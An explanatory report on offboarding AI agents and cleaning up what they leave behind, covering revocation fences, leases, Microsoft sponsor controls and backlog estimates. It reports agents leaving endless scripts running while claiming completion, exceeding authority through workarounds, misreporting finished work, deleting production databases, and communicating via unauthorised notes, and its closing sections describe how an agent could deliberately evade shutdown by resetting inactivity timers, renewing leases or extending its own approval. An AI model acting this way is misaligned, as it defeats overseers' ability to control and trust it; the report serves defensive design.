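The fences are necessary because a provider can still be holding work it accepted while the permission was valid. A fence at the program that sends the invoices would stop any invoices still waiting to go out, but it would not recall those that customers had already received.

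The fourth step prevents a mistake that is easy to make when each system reports only on itself. Suppose the queue reports that it is empty just after passing on a message, and the next program reports that it is empty just before receiving it. Both reports are true, but the message still exists. If T is the set of messages on the fixed list, S the set that systems recorded sending, and R the set whose ending they recorded, the answer can be "finished" only if

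S = T = R

Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate could cancel out.

Removal is "not finished" if there is evidence that a job is still live, even if other evidence is missing. If there is no evidence of a live job but a report is missing or contradicts another, the answer is "cannot tell", and waiting longer never changes it to "finished". The federal identity cards with blank revocation dates would count as "cannot tell".

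### Sparing work that someone else needs

Agents often share programs. Suppose the billing agent uses a program that also prepares monthly reports under the finance team's permission. Deleting everything connected to the agent would stop the reports, but if the administrator leaves the program alone, it may continue to act on the agent's old permission.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to record the smallest sets of permissions that would allow each piece of work. If the engineer's permission and the finance team's permission are each enough alone, they form separate sets, and the work can continue under the finance team's permission after the engineer's ends. If the work needs both, they form a single set, and the work must stop when the engineer's permission ends.

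Even when B is available, as in the first case, the system must check that B is still valid and switch the work to it in a single step, without changing what the work may do. Otherwise somebody could preserve the agent's old authority just by putting another team's name on it. This resembles giving the engineer's nightly job a new owner, except that the system also checks whether the new owner has the authority to run it.

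### Test results and limits

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the procedure in 17 scenarios, and all 17 ended as they had specified in advance. This doesn't mean that the procedure removed 17 agents, because in some scenarios the expected result was a failure:

| What the controller did | Scenarios | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task only | 2 | Accepted |
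| Cancelled and retired the permission, without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled, retired the permission and installed a fence | 2 | Refused |
| The same, followed by a restart or an attempt by a program with outdated information | 2 | Refused |

The other scenarios covered matters such as missing reports, messages in transit and shared work. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

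The tests used simulated providers, with no real cloud account, queue service or payment company. They show that the logic works as designed and that the fence is what stops a late action, but not that real providers would install fences or issue the necessary receipts.

When the answer is "finished", the procedure issues a certificate, which means only that the retired permission can't cause any new effect on the listed systems. It doesn't prove that every process has stopped, that the task succeeded, or that anyone has undone the agent's earlier actions. An idle test server could therefore keep running after the certificate is issued, because the cloud provider accepted the request to start it long before the shutdown. In offboarding terms, the procedure is very thorough revocation, but it doesn't include teardown.

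The proof also assumes that the list of systems is complete. If a provider is missing from the list, the certificate doesn't cover it, and the answer might wrongly be "finished". Organisations that don't know how many login keys they have would struggle to write a complete list. If a provider is listed but offers no way to check or block pending work, the answer remains "cannot tell". Zhu and Wang argue that no better checking program could avoid this, because two such providers can look identical from outside even if only one still has an action waiting.

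### Revoking an agent's access and deleting its identity

In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that develops sign-in standards, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025). The paper applies the distinction between revocation and deprovisioning to agents. A revoked agent may still have its registration and its trusted connections to other systems, which someone could use again.

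To remove an agent, a company would delete its identity from the central directory, which would also cancel its credentials. The directory would then notify every connected system, which would remove the agent from its access lists. The company would also have to transfer or shut down any resources the agent owned. Many companies already use a standard called SCIM to create and delete staff accounts across systems, and an experimental draft would extend it to agents.

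South calls deprovisioning agents "a fundamentally distinct and more critical challenge" than removing people or ordinary software. But the proposed remedy is much the same as for staff, and it has the same weakness, because the deletion notice reaches only connected systems. A payment company that accepted a callback from the billing agent probably wouldn't receive the notice.

Delegation is a more convincing reason to treat agents differently. With some kinds of token, an agent can make a more limited copy for a sub-agent without contacting the service that issued the original. That service may then have no list of the copies to cancel. South describes this problem as largely unsolved and suggests limiting how many times a permission can be used, which would reduce the damage if revocation comes late. A limit of 500 emails would suit the billing test, but it would not stop the 500 invoices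 already in the queue.

Deleting an identity can also destroy useful evidence. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent can be registered, active, suspended or retired. A retired agent has no access, but its record remains. This is compatible with South's advice if the company deletes the agent's access everywhere and keeps only a description of the agent. Someone who finds a strange callback a year later could then look up which agent created it and who was responsible.

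Surapani and colleagues also suggest events that should trigger revocation, including the end of a task, a leaked credential, the removal of a tool, or a change of model. Completing a task would then count as an end event, which agents often lack. An agent should also need new approval when it gains a tool, for example when one that could only read a calendar becomes able to send email. This resembles reviewing an employee's access when they move to another department, which the federal agencies often failed to do.

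The four states come from a review of 89 sources, and Surapani and colleagues report no trial of them. The states also can't help with an agent that nobody registered. Surapani and colleagues warn that strict rules can lead employees to create agents in secret, so they recommend making registration easier than avoiding it.

### Permissions that end with a subtask

An agent may need some permissions for only a few minutes of a long task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws each temporary permission when the subtask that required it ends.

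Someone first writes a task contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what else it may request, and which event ends each extra permission. In one example, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from one program file into another. It starts with access to the first file and requests access to the second, which PORTICO grants. When the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws access to the second file, and any later attempt to use that permission fails before changing anything.

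PORTICO runs these tests itself rather than relying on the agent's statement that the subtask is complete. This is sensible, since agents sometimes report unfinished work as complete.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its subtask had ended, and the comparison system allowed all ten. That difference was almost inevitable, because only PORTICO withdrew permissions. The more useful finding is that both systems completed their tasks equally often, so withdrawing permissions did not make the agent worse at its work. The test doesn't show how often an agent would try to reuse an old permission unprompted.

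Writing the contract may be the hardest part, because one that is too strict stops legitimate work and one that is too generous gives the agent access it doesn't need. PORTICO also can't control a tool that the agent reaches by another route. An action may already be in progress when its permission ends, so the system must check the permission again just before the action takes effect. Zhu and Wang's fences serve the same purpose at outside providers. Neither approach deletes files, servers or databases that the agent created while it had permission.

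### Microsoft's human sponsors

Companies can already give agents their own identities in Microsoft's directory. Every such identity must have a sponsor, who decides whether to renew or remove the agent. Some kinds of group can also be sponsors, so that an agent still has a sponsor when one person leaves. However, each member of the group may assume that somebody else is looking after the agent.

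Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to agents when their sponsor leaves. *Manage agent identities in your organization*, in the edition for Microsoft's cloud in China, says that the agents transfer automatically to the sponsor's manager. But in Microsoft's setup instructions, the transfer is a task that an administrator selects when creating an offboarding workflow. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without these workflows, the agents "silently transfer".

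The software company Simform points out the conflict and adds that the transfer task works only if the directory lists a manager for the person leaving. A customer could settle the question by creating a trial agent, offboarding its sponsor and checking who becomes responsible. If the transfer is automatic but nobody is notified, the new sponsor may not know that the agent exists, and nobody would be looking after it.

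Having a sponsor also doesn't ensure that anyone asks whether the agent is still useful. Microsoft (2026) said in a May forum reply that customers could require sponsors to review their agents regularly, but that these reviews were "handled manually". Microsoft has since released preview features for regular reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party tracker that uses AI to summarise changes in Microsoft's documentation.

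Another preview feature is an inactivity timer that administrators can turn on. It notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it after 455. Like other inactivity timers, it would disable an agent that works once a year and miss an orphaned one that runs every day. But a company that needed the yearly agent would have a year to discover the mistake before the timer deleted the disabled agent.

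According to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), sponsors can disable or delete an agent, but only an owner or administrator can restore it. Reversible deletion is helpful, but a sponsor who is unsure whether anyone needs an agent may still hesitate to delete it if they would need someone else to undo a mistake.

In an emergency, an administrator can disable a blueprint, the template used to create agent identities. Microsoft says this instantly blocks all the blueprint's agents, but according to Entra Diff, it can also disrupt agents at other organisations that use the same blueprint. Disabling a blueprint also doesn't include a check like Zhu and Wang's for work that someone else is entitled to continue.

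### Agents missing from the list

These controls work only for agents in Microsoft's system. According to a figure cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as independent identities. Another 45.6 percent run them on shared keys. If five agents share one key, a company can't revoke one agent's access without replacing the key for the other four, just as it has to change a shared password when one employee leaves.

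Even for agents Microsoft knows about, its list of those without an owner can miss many that are orphaned. *Control 3.6*, an unofficial guide for US financial companies, describes five situations that can leave an agent orphaned:

- Nobody assigned an owner.
- The owner or sponsor has left.
- The employee who built the agent has left.
- Someone has deleted the environment the agent belonged to.
- Nobody has used the agent for a set period.

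The "ownerless" list covers only the first. The last describes an agent that is dormant but may still have an owner. The guide treats unregistered agents separately, because a company has to find them before it can check who owns them.

Some government versions of Microsoft's cloud did not yet have the automated features in April 2026. For financial companies using those versions, *Control 3.6* recommends comparing the agent register every quarter with a list of staff who left in the previous 90 days. USCIS was developing the same matching method for staff accounts. An agent could remain orphaned for almost three months before the next check, and the comparison would miss any agent not in the register.

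Deleting an agent's identity may leave related accounts behind. Some agents in Microsoft's system have a separate user account, for example, to handle email. Microsoft's deletion instructions once included a note for its engineers to confirm whether deleting the identity also removed this account. Entra Diff records the note's removal but not the answer.

### Official guidance

Government work on agents is less advanced than Microsoft's product. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that NIST's concept paper on agent identity identified five areas for work but gave no guidance on implementation. The United States had started an AI Agent Standards Initiative that February. Singapore had published guidance covering false identities and sign-in controls in October 2025, followed by a governance framework for agents in January 2026.

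Otsuka and colleagues concluded that no single standard covered the whole life of an agent's identity. Existing standards were most mature at confirming which program was making a request and weaker on delegation, especially when one agent passes authority to another and that agent passes it on again. South found revocation hardest in such chains of delegation.

A company could start cleaning up today, without waiting for a new standard, by applying NIST's existing rules for service accounts to an agent's account. But those rules don't cover the servers, callbacks and schedules an agent may leave behind, and they don't specify which event means that an agent has finished.

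### What these methods would miss

| Method | End event | Owner | Inventory | Surviving references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Wang's procedure | Someone must start it | Not covered | Needs a complete list of systems | Blocks late actions, but only on listed systems |
| South's deletion notices | Someone must delete the identity | Recommends automated transfer | Reach connected systems only | Remove entries in connected access lists |
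| Surapani and colleagues' four states | Suggests several, including task completion | Recorded at registration | Covers registered agents only | Not covered |
| PORTICO | Ends temporary permissions after subtasks | Not covered | Covers only tools it controls | Not covered |
| Microsoft's agent identities | Sponsor's departure or inactivity | Required | Misses agents outside its system | Not covered |

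The most important thing missing for the billing agent is a list of everything it created. The program that carries out the agent's actions could build this list as it runs, recording the task and a responsible person for each server, key, callback and schedule. Kubernetes already keeps similar records for the objects it manages. Zhu and Wang's procedure needs such records for anything that could still use the agent's authority, but a full cleanup would also need them for idle servers and stored data.

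With that list, an administrator could remove the agent in a safe order:

1. Retire the agent's permission, stop its sub-agent and block the queued invoices.
2. Cancel the callback and the hourly check while the server still exists, so that no payment notices go to its old address.
3. Ask whether any colleague has started using the test server or database, and transfer what they need to a new owner.
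4. Delete the rest, keeping a recoverable copy of the data for a time.
5. Delete the agent's identity and any related accounts, but keep the record of what it created.
6. Check again a week later for anything that a missed job has recreated.

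## What does the record predict for cleaning up after AI agents at scale?

An administrator could follow those six steps for one billing agent in an afternoon. But a large company may run millions of agent tasks a year, and nobody has published a count of what such tasks leave behind. Any forecast has to start from older experience, and it will depend on whether an agent is most like an employee, a service account or a cloud server.

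### Employee, service account or cloud server?

South recommends that companies offboard an agent like a "non-human employee", through a structured procedure. This suits an agent that has answered suppliers' questions for two years, because employees depend on its work and somebody has to take it over. It suits the engineer's billing agent less well, because that agent might work for only 20 minutes and no company will have staff work through an exit procedure for each of several thousand agents a day.

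South also expects most companies to treat agents as a kind of service account in the near term, adding details such as the agent's model, provider and version. Bradshaw (2026) argues against this in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, using an invented case. A company in a hurry lets a purchasing agent use an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, an audit finds that the agent has placed orders outside company policy, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. Bradshaw blames the lack of a named sponsor, credentials that lasted too long, and the lack of enforced limits on what the agent could do by itself.

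A badly written script with the same account could have done some of this damage, but a script keeps doing what its author wrote. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that a service account's identity is static, while an agent's goal, model and skills can change. This difference matters a great deal for deciding what an agent may do, but less for cleaning up, because the reviewer of an old account mainly needs to know whether anyone still uses it.

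A cloud server also resembles an agent in that a program can create it in minutes, label it, and delete it with one command. But an agent can be harder to track than a server or an ordinary program, since an ordinary program usually has a clear start and end. According to *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), an agent may last for days or weeks, sit idle until something triggers it, and keep its identity while the process that runs it restarts or moves to another machine.

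Cloud servers are the best precedent for estimating the backlog of resources that AI agents leave behind, because a task's leftovers are mostly servers, databases, keys and schedules that somebody could list and delete. Service accounts are a better precedent for agents that run for months, whose credentials need an owner and regular review. Employee offboarding is a useful precedent mainly when a person has to take over the agent's work.

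### Ordinary software retirement, or something new?

Some practitioners see little new in this. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault, who heads agent services at the technology company Concentrix, describes shutting down an agent as another case of change management, with the usual rollback plans, audit trails and dependency checks. He recommends studying the agent's last 60 days of activity and finding out whom its removal would affect. He would then deactivate the agent without deleting it, and keep its instructions and reference material in case the company has to restore it.

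South considers agents fundamentally different because they act quickly, work across several organisations' systems and can pass authority to sub-agents.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bourgault describes the planned retirement of one known agent, while South worries most about an agent that an attacker has taken over. A company has time to study 60 days of activity before a planned retirement, but not when an attacker controls the agent.

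However, Bourgault's method would be hard to apply at scale. If agents created 2.5 million lasting items a year, spending one minute on each would take about 42,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 21 people. A 60-day audit would also find no activity to study for many agents. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks and found that about 76 percent of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, though some of them run only once a quarter.

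Even for a single agent, the familiar steps can leave an access setting behind. Will Pocknell of Insight, a technology services company, told IT Brew about agents that have an identity in Microsoft's directory but also work in Google's cloud, because an administrator has set Google's cloud to trust credentials from Microsoft's directory. Someone has to remove that setting as well, or it could give another identity more access than it should have.

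### What makes agents harder to clean up after

Agents have no personnel record, and many of their tasks have no clear ending. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers tried to draw agents into endless loops with ordinary chat requests. In one failed attempt, a researcher asked an agent to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed, and the agent stopped after about three minutes.

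The researcher then asked the same agent to write the time of its latest check into a file and to monitor whether the file became outdated. The agent started two background scripts that would run forever and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, the agent correctly mentioned wasted resources and the difficulty of stopping the scripts later, but it left both running. In another attempt, two agents each had to reply whenever the other posted a message. One of them scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely, and the exchange lasted at least nine days.

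These tests don't show how often agents start endless jobs, because the researchers were trying to cause them. But many office requests are equally vague about when to stop. A person who hears "keep an eye on this file" will usually stop when the project is over, even if nobody says so.

A task can also change while the agent works on it. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) describes agents that keep a legitimate goal but invent workarounds that exceed their authority. For example, the billing agent might find that the payment company's test site is down and build an imitation of it on a new server. The engineer who approved the billing test wouldn't know the server exists and might not think to look for it when the test ends.

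Some tasks end before cleanup can begin. Many companies run agents in containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. Docker, a common container platform, stops a container by signalling the program to finish, waiting ten seconds by default, and then killing it if it is still running. A killed program cannot run the code meant to delete its servers.

*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 publicly available agent systems built with the popular LangGraph framework and designed to run in containers. Only 22 created sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) or resources that cost money. Fourteen of the 22 would leave these running if killed, because they released them only through shutdown code or not at all.

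Mastouri and colleagues judged this from the code because a live test would have required paid accounts with the providers. When they tested other weaknesses on running systems, 14 of the 16 failures they predicted occurred. They also found that restarting an interrupted task can repeat the step it was on. If that step had just rented a server, the agent may rent a second one and keep a record of only one.

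Sub-agents give administrators more to find. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in *Ring-0 by Default* and found that sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions. A sub-agent that only has to write test invoices may therefore be able to rent servers because its parent can. They also found that an agent's tools could report a task as stopped while its process kept running, so an administrator who trusted the report would not look for the process. This happened because the task number referred to a wrapper program instead of the process itself.

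It can also be hard to tell which items an agent created. South notes that when an agent acts for a user, the logs often look the same as if the user had acted. If 400 servers appear under the departing engineer's name, the logs may not show which ones the engineer chose to start.

### What makes agents easier to clean up after

Agents do most of their work through software interfaces, where a company can log every request. The company can also record details about each agent from the start, and Surapani and colleagues suggest registering its owner, purpose, creation time, permitted tools and right to create sub-agents. The company could then copy these details into its list of what each agent creates, giving those resources a record that the departing engineer's test server lacked.

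Such logs cover only the systems the company connects to them. SC Media's *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform* (2026) reports that Orchid, which sells identity software, found that two-thirds of non-human accounts originate inside individual applications, beyond the reach of standard identity tools. If the billing agent opens an account on an invoicing website, the cloud provider's log will not show it.

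A second advantage is that an agent has no career to protect. Administrators leave old servers alone partly because they will get the blame if somebody needed one. But that fear also prevents accidents, because an administrator who is afraid of deleting the wrong database will probably check twice. Agents have already deleted live databases that a second check would have saved.

Agents and the software around them can also clean up without waiting for a person. *ThunderAgent* (2026) describes a system for running many agents at once that ties sandboxes and network connections to the agent program using them. The system reclaims these resources as soon as the program ends, and disk use stayed nearly constant over time. Kubernetes applies the same idea when it deletes child objects with their parent, and both approaches have the same limit. *Planarian* (2026) helps explain why. The software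 that runs an agent normally removes its container at the end of a task, but the agent may also have changed services outside the container. For example, the callback that the billing agent registered with the payment company would remain.

An agent's credentials can be easier to control than an employee's, because an employee may remember a password. Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket told IT Brew that he had used a program that holds the keys and grants agents access on request, so that the agents never see the keys. An agent that has never seen a key can't leave a copy in a script. Greene also recommends a separate key for each agent, so that if charges on a key start climbing, the company knows which agent is causing them.

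### Estimating the backlog

The number of leftovers at any moment depends on three things:

backlog = items created per day × share missed × average days until found

If cleanup misses ten items a day and somebody finds each one after 30 days, there will be 300 leftovers at any time. This is a form of Little's law, from the mathematics of queues. It holds even if people find some items within an hour and others after years, as long as the average time to find an item and the number missed each day stay roughly steady.

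The following example is for a company with 10,000 employees. All the inputs are assumptions.

| | Departing staff | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Events a year | 1,500 departures | 50 million tasks |
| Lasting items | 20 per departure | One for every 20 tasks |
| Items that need removing each day | 82 | 6,849 |
| Share missed | 33 percent | 1 percent |
| Items missed each day | 27 | 68 |
| Average days until found | 30 | 180 |
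| Backlog | 814 | About 12,300 |

For staff, "created per day" means the number of items that become due for removal each day because staff leave. The 33 percent is the share of people leaving USCIS who kept network access too long, and the 30 days is that agency's inactivity timer. Both figures come from network accounts, which exit procedures handle best, so they are probably too low for servers and keys. If cleanup missed half of the items and took a year to find the missed ones, departing staff would leave a backlog of 15,000, which is more than the agents' total, so the example doesn't prove that agents must leave the larger backlog.

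Fifty million tasks a year is about 20 per employee per working day, and one lasting item for every 20 tasks adds up to about one item per employee per day. Neither rate seems impossible for a company that uses agents heavily, though many companies are far below both.

Nobody has measured what share of items cleanup after agents misses. The study of killed containers gives a rough check on the 1 percent figure. In that study, 14 of 22 systems (64 percent) left resources running after a kill. If one task in 100 ends in a kill, and 64 percent of those tasks leave their resources running, kills alone would make the missed share 0.64 percent. Scripts that never end, forgotten callbacks and duplicate servers would add to that. However, the sample is small, and this calculation applies a share of systems to tasks.

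The Arrakis figures allow a similar check on the 180-day assumption. Besides the 76 percent of agents that had not run for 60 days, Pogorelec reports that 44 percent had not run for 180 days, so 58 percent of the agents idle for at least 60 days had been idle for at least 180. If agents become idle at a steady pace, and a constant share of the idle ones start running again or lose their access each day, an agent stays idle for about 220 days on average. The true average is probably longer, because the number of agents has probably been growing and many have not existed long enough to reach 180 days. These figures cover idle agents rather than things that agents made, but they suggest that 180 days is not an extreme assumption.

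The backlog from agents is 15 times as large as the backlog from departures. Agents create about 83 times as many items, but cleanup misses only 1/33 as large a share of them, so agents add about two and a half times as many leftovers each day. The remaining factor of six comes from the assumption that agents' leftovers take six times as long to find. If both kinds took 30 days to find, the agents' backlog would be about 2,050.

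Changing one input at a time has these effects on the agents' backlog:

| Change | Backlog |
|---|---|
| None | About 12,300 |
| 100 million tasks a year | About 24,700 |
| One lasting item for every 100 tasks | About 2,500 |
| 0.1 percent missed | About 1,230 |
| 33 percent missed, as with leavers at USCIS | About 407,000 |
| Found after 30 days | About 2,050 |
| Found after three years | About 75,000 |

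The backlog is proportional to each input, so halving any one of them halves the backlog. Companies are unlikely to want fewer tasks, since they use agents to do that work. Reducing the missed share means finding and fixing each cause, from killed containers to unrecorded sub-agents. The time until discovery is usually easier to shorten.

An inactivity timer is one way to shorten it. Judging by the Arrakis figures, a 90-day timer like Microsoft's would disable between 44 and 76 percent of enabled agents. These would include some that run once a quarter, because a quarter can last 92 days. The timer would not stop the scripts in *Agents of Chaos*, which run endlessly.

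The formula can mislead a company that has just started using agents. If each leftover goes unfound for 180 days, the backlog starts at zero and grows by 68 a day for six months before it levels off. A count after the first month would show only about 2,000.

If each leftover had a one in 10,000 chance of abuse each month, as in the earlier example about deleting a server, the staff backlog of 814 would lead to about one case a year and the agents' backlog to about 15. Real risks vary widely, because a key to an AI model is worth much more to a thief than an empty folder. Arrakis found that about a quarter of dormant agents would start in response to an unsigned request from outside the company. In some cases, anyone who knew the right web address could run the agent with all the access it still had.

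### What a one-day lease would change

A lease limits the third factor. If everything an agent creates expires after one day unless somebody renews it, a missed item can last at most a day, and the backlog in the example falls from about 12,300 to about 68, or to about 480 with seven-day leases. Unrenewed items disappear on their own, so they don't need an owner and nobody has to notice that the task has ended.

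Leases would help even if agents never cleaned up. A one-day lease would hold the backlog to about 6,850, little more than half the backlog with nearly perfect cleanup and no leases.

These figures assume that the lease covers everything. If it covered 95 percent of items and the rest remained for 180 days on average, as before, the backlog would be about 680, and the 5 percent without a lease would make up nine-tenths of it. If the lease covered only a third of items, which may be realistic if Orchid's figure for accounts inside applications also applies to what agents create, the backlog would still be about 8,200. A company would then gain more by extending leases to more systems than by shortening existing ones.

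Leases also create work, because somebody has to decide on each renewal. If people needed one in every 100 of the lasting items for a month, about 2,050 items would need renewing on any given day. South warns that people who face too many permission requests start to approve them without thinking. The company could cut the number of decisions to about 68 a day by granting a month at the first renewal, but an item renewed by mistake could then last a month instead of a day.

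South also considers time limits poorly suited to agents that act very fast. A lease controls how many leftovers exist at once, but an agent can still do a lot of damage in a day. The operator of the DN42 agent, for example, was billed for its duplicate servers. A company would also need limits on spending or on the number of actions.

### Predictions that could prove wrong

The older record and the early evidence on agents support five predictions. A company could test each of them with its own records.

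1. Cleanup after agents will miss a smaller share of items than cleanup after departing staff, but companies that use agents heavily will still have more leftovers from agents. This depends on volume. With the numbers of items in the example, and the same time to discovery for both, the prediction fails if cleanup after agents misses fewer than one item in 250.
2. If a company ties teardown to the end of each task, most of the remaining leftovers will come from tasks that crashed or that somebody stopped. This will prove wrong if an inventory before and after a large sample of tasks shows that those that finished normally left more than half.
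3. If a company puts short leases on cloud resources only, most of its leftovers older than a month will be somewhere else, such as in accounts inside applications or callbacks at other companies. The prediction fails if a thorough search finds most of them in the cloud account, which could happen if people renew leases without checking what they are for.
4. If employees have to decide about dozens of renewals a day, they will soon approve nearly all of them. A company could test this by adding requests for servers that have no purpose. If employees reject most of those, the prediction is wrong.
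5. An agent that has to clean up after another agent will do better with a list of what the first one created, provided that the surrounding software made the list. Without one, it may accept a forgotten server as part of the intended setup, just as agents accepted unfinished programming work. The prediction fails if agents with the list leave just as much behind, or delete more things that people need.

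The fifth is the least certain, given the benchmark in which more information about a failed attempt sometimes made agents do worse.

### When an agent keeps itself running on purpose

All of this concerns leftovers that remain through neglect. An agent might also deliberately keep itself running, for example by copying its credentials to another machine before a shutdown. The closest human case is an employee who plans to come back and sets up a hidden account before leaving. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Schuett (2026) made a related comparison in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, arguing that agents can resemble a dangerous insider because they have legitimate credentials and can improvise.

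Rates of neglect are very weak evidence about this danger. USCIS auditors counted accounts that stayed open too long, and they would have found the same 33 percent whether none or ten of those former employees meant to return. Similarly, a company that finds thousands of forgotten test servers has learned nothing about whether any agent is trying to avoid being shut down.

The backlog formula also stops working, because it assumes that a leftover does nothing to affect how soon somebody finds it. An agent that acts to avoid removal can sign in regularly to reset an inactivity timer, request a lease renewal with a plausible reason, or move to a system with no logs.

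Neglect can make deliberate persistence harder to detect. The company in the example misses about 25,000 items a year. Suppose agents left five of those on purpose. If the security team examined 100 at random, it would have about a 2 percent chance of finding any of the five. With one-day leases on everything, the team would have only about 68 leftovers to examine on any day, and anything older than a day would stand out.

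### What this means for rules on unsupervised agents

A regulator or company might want to forbid agents from running, or leaving anything running, without human supervision. Under a strict version of this rule, the company in the example would commit about 68 new breaches a day through neglect alone. Even if it missed only one item in 10,000 during cleanup, it would still commit about 250 a year. Nobody could investigate thousands of forgotten servers and callbacks as though each were an attempt to escape control. The rule would also penalize honest companies, because a company that searched carefully would report more breaches than one that didn't look.

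A workable rule needs some tolerance, and a time limit is a better way to provide it than a permitted number of leftovers, which would still reward companies for not looking. The rule could require everything an agent starts to end within 24 hours unless somebody approves more time. Forgetting a test server would then not be a breach, because the server would expire. If a server were still running after two days without approval, the limit would have failed or something would have bypassed it, and either would be worth investigating.

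The time limit should start when a person approves the work and should not restart each time the agent acts, or a job that runs every hour would never expire. The limit should also cover everything that comes from the original task. Otherwise an agent could start a copy of itself after 23 hours, and the copy would get another full day. The agent should not be able to approve its own extension. Soto makes the same point about tasks that change, and argues that the surrounding system has to decide whether a new action is permitted, since the agent is trying to complete the task.

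The strongest argument against tolerating leftovers is that it also protects an agent that persists on purpose. Software can do a lot in a day, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups needed only nine seconds. Another agent might also find and use whatever a rule tolerates, such as a forgotten account. SC Media reports that agents can inherit access through dormant accounts and credentials written into program code, and can then quickly gain more permissions.

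Early signs of trouble can look ordinary, as they did with the unauthorised message board on OpenAI's server. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the board and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Pogorelec. Agents often started these exchanges by leaving notes to themselves, which a rule that allowed forgotten files to remain for 180 days would have left in place. A one-day limit on files on the shared server would have kept erasing the notes, though the agents might have found another way to leave messages, as they did after OpenAI rebuilt the server.

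The rule could address part of this objection by allowing forgotten items but not actions that rarely result from neglect, such as an agent extending its own approval, hiding a scheduled job or recreating something an administrator has just deleted. These actions don't prove intent, because a faulty program that retries a failed step could also recreate a deleted server. But they would be rare enough for someone to investigate each one.

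Regulators could also shorten the limit. With a one-hour limit, the example company would have only about three leftovers at a time, and an agent trying to persist would have much less time to act unnoticed. But every task longer than an hour would need someone's approval to continue, and people asked for approval that often would probably stop reading the requests.
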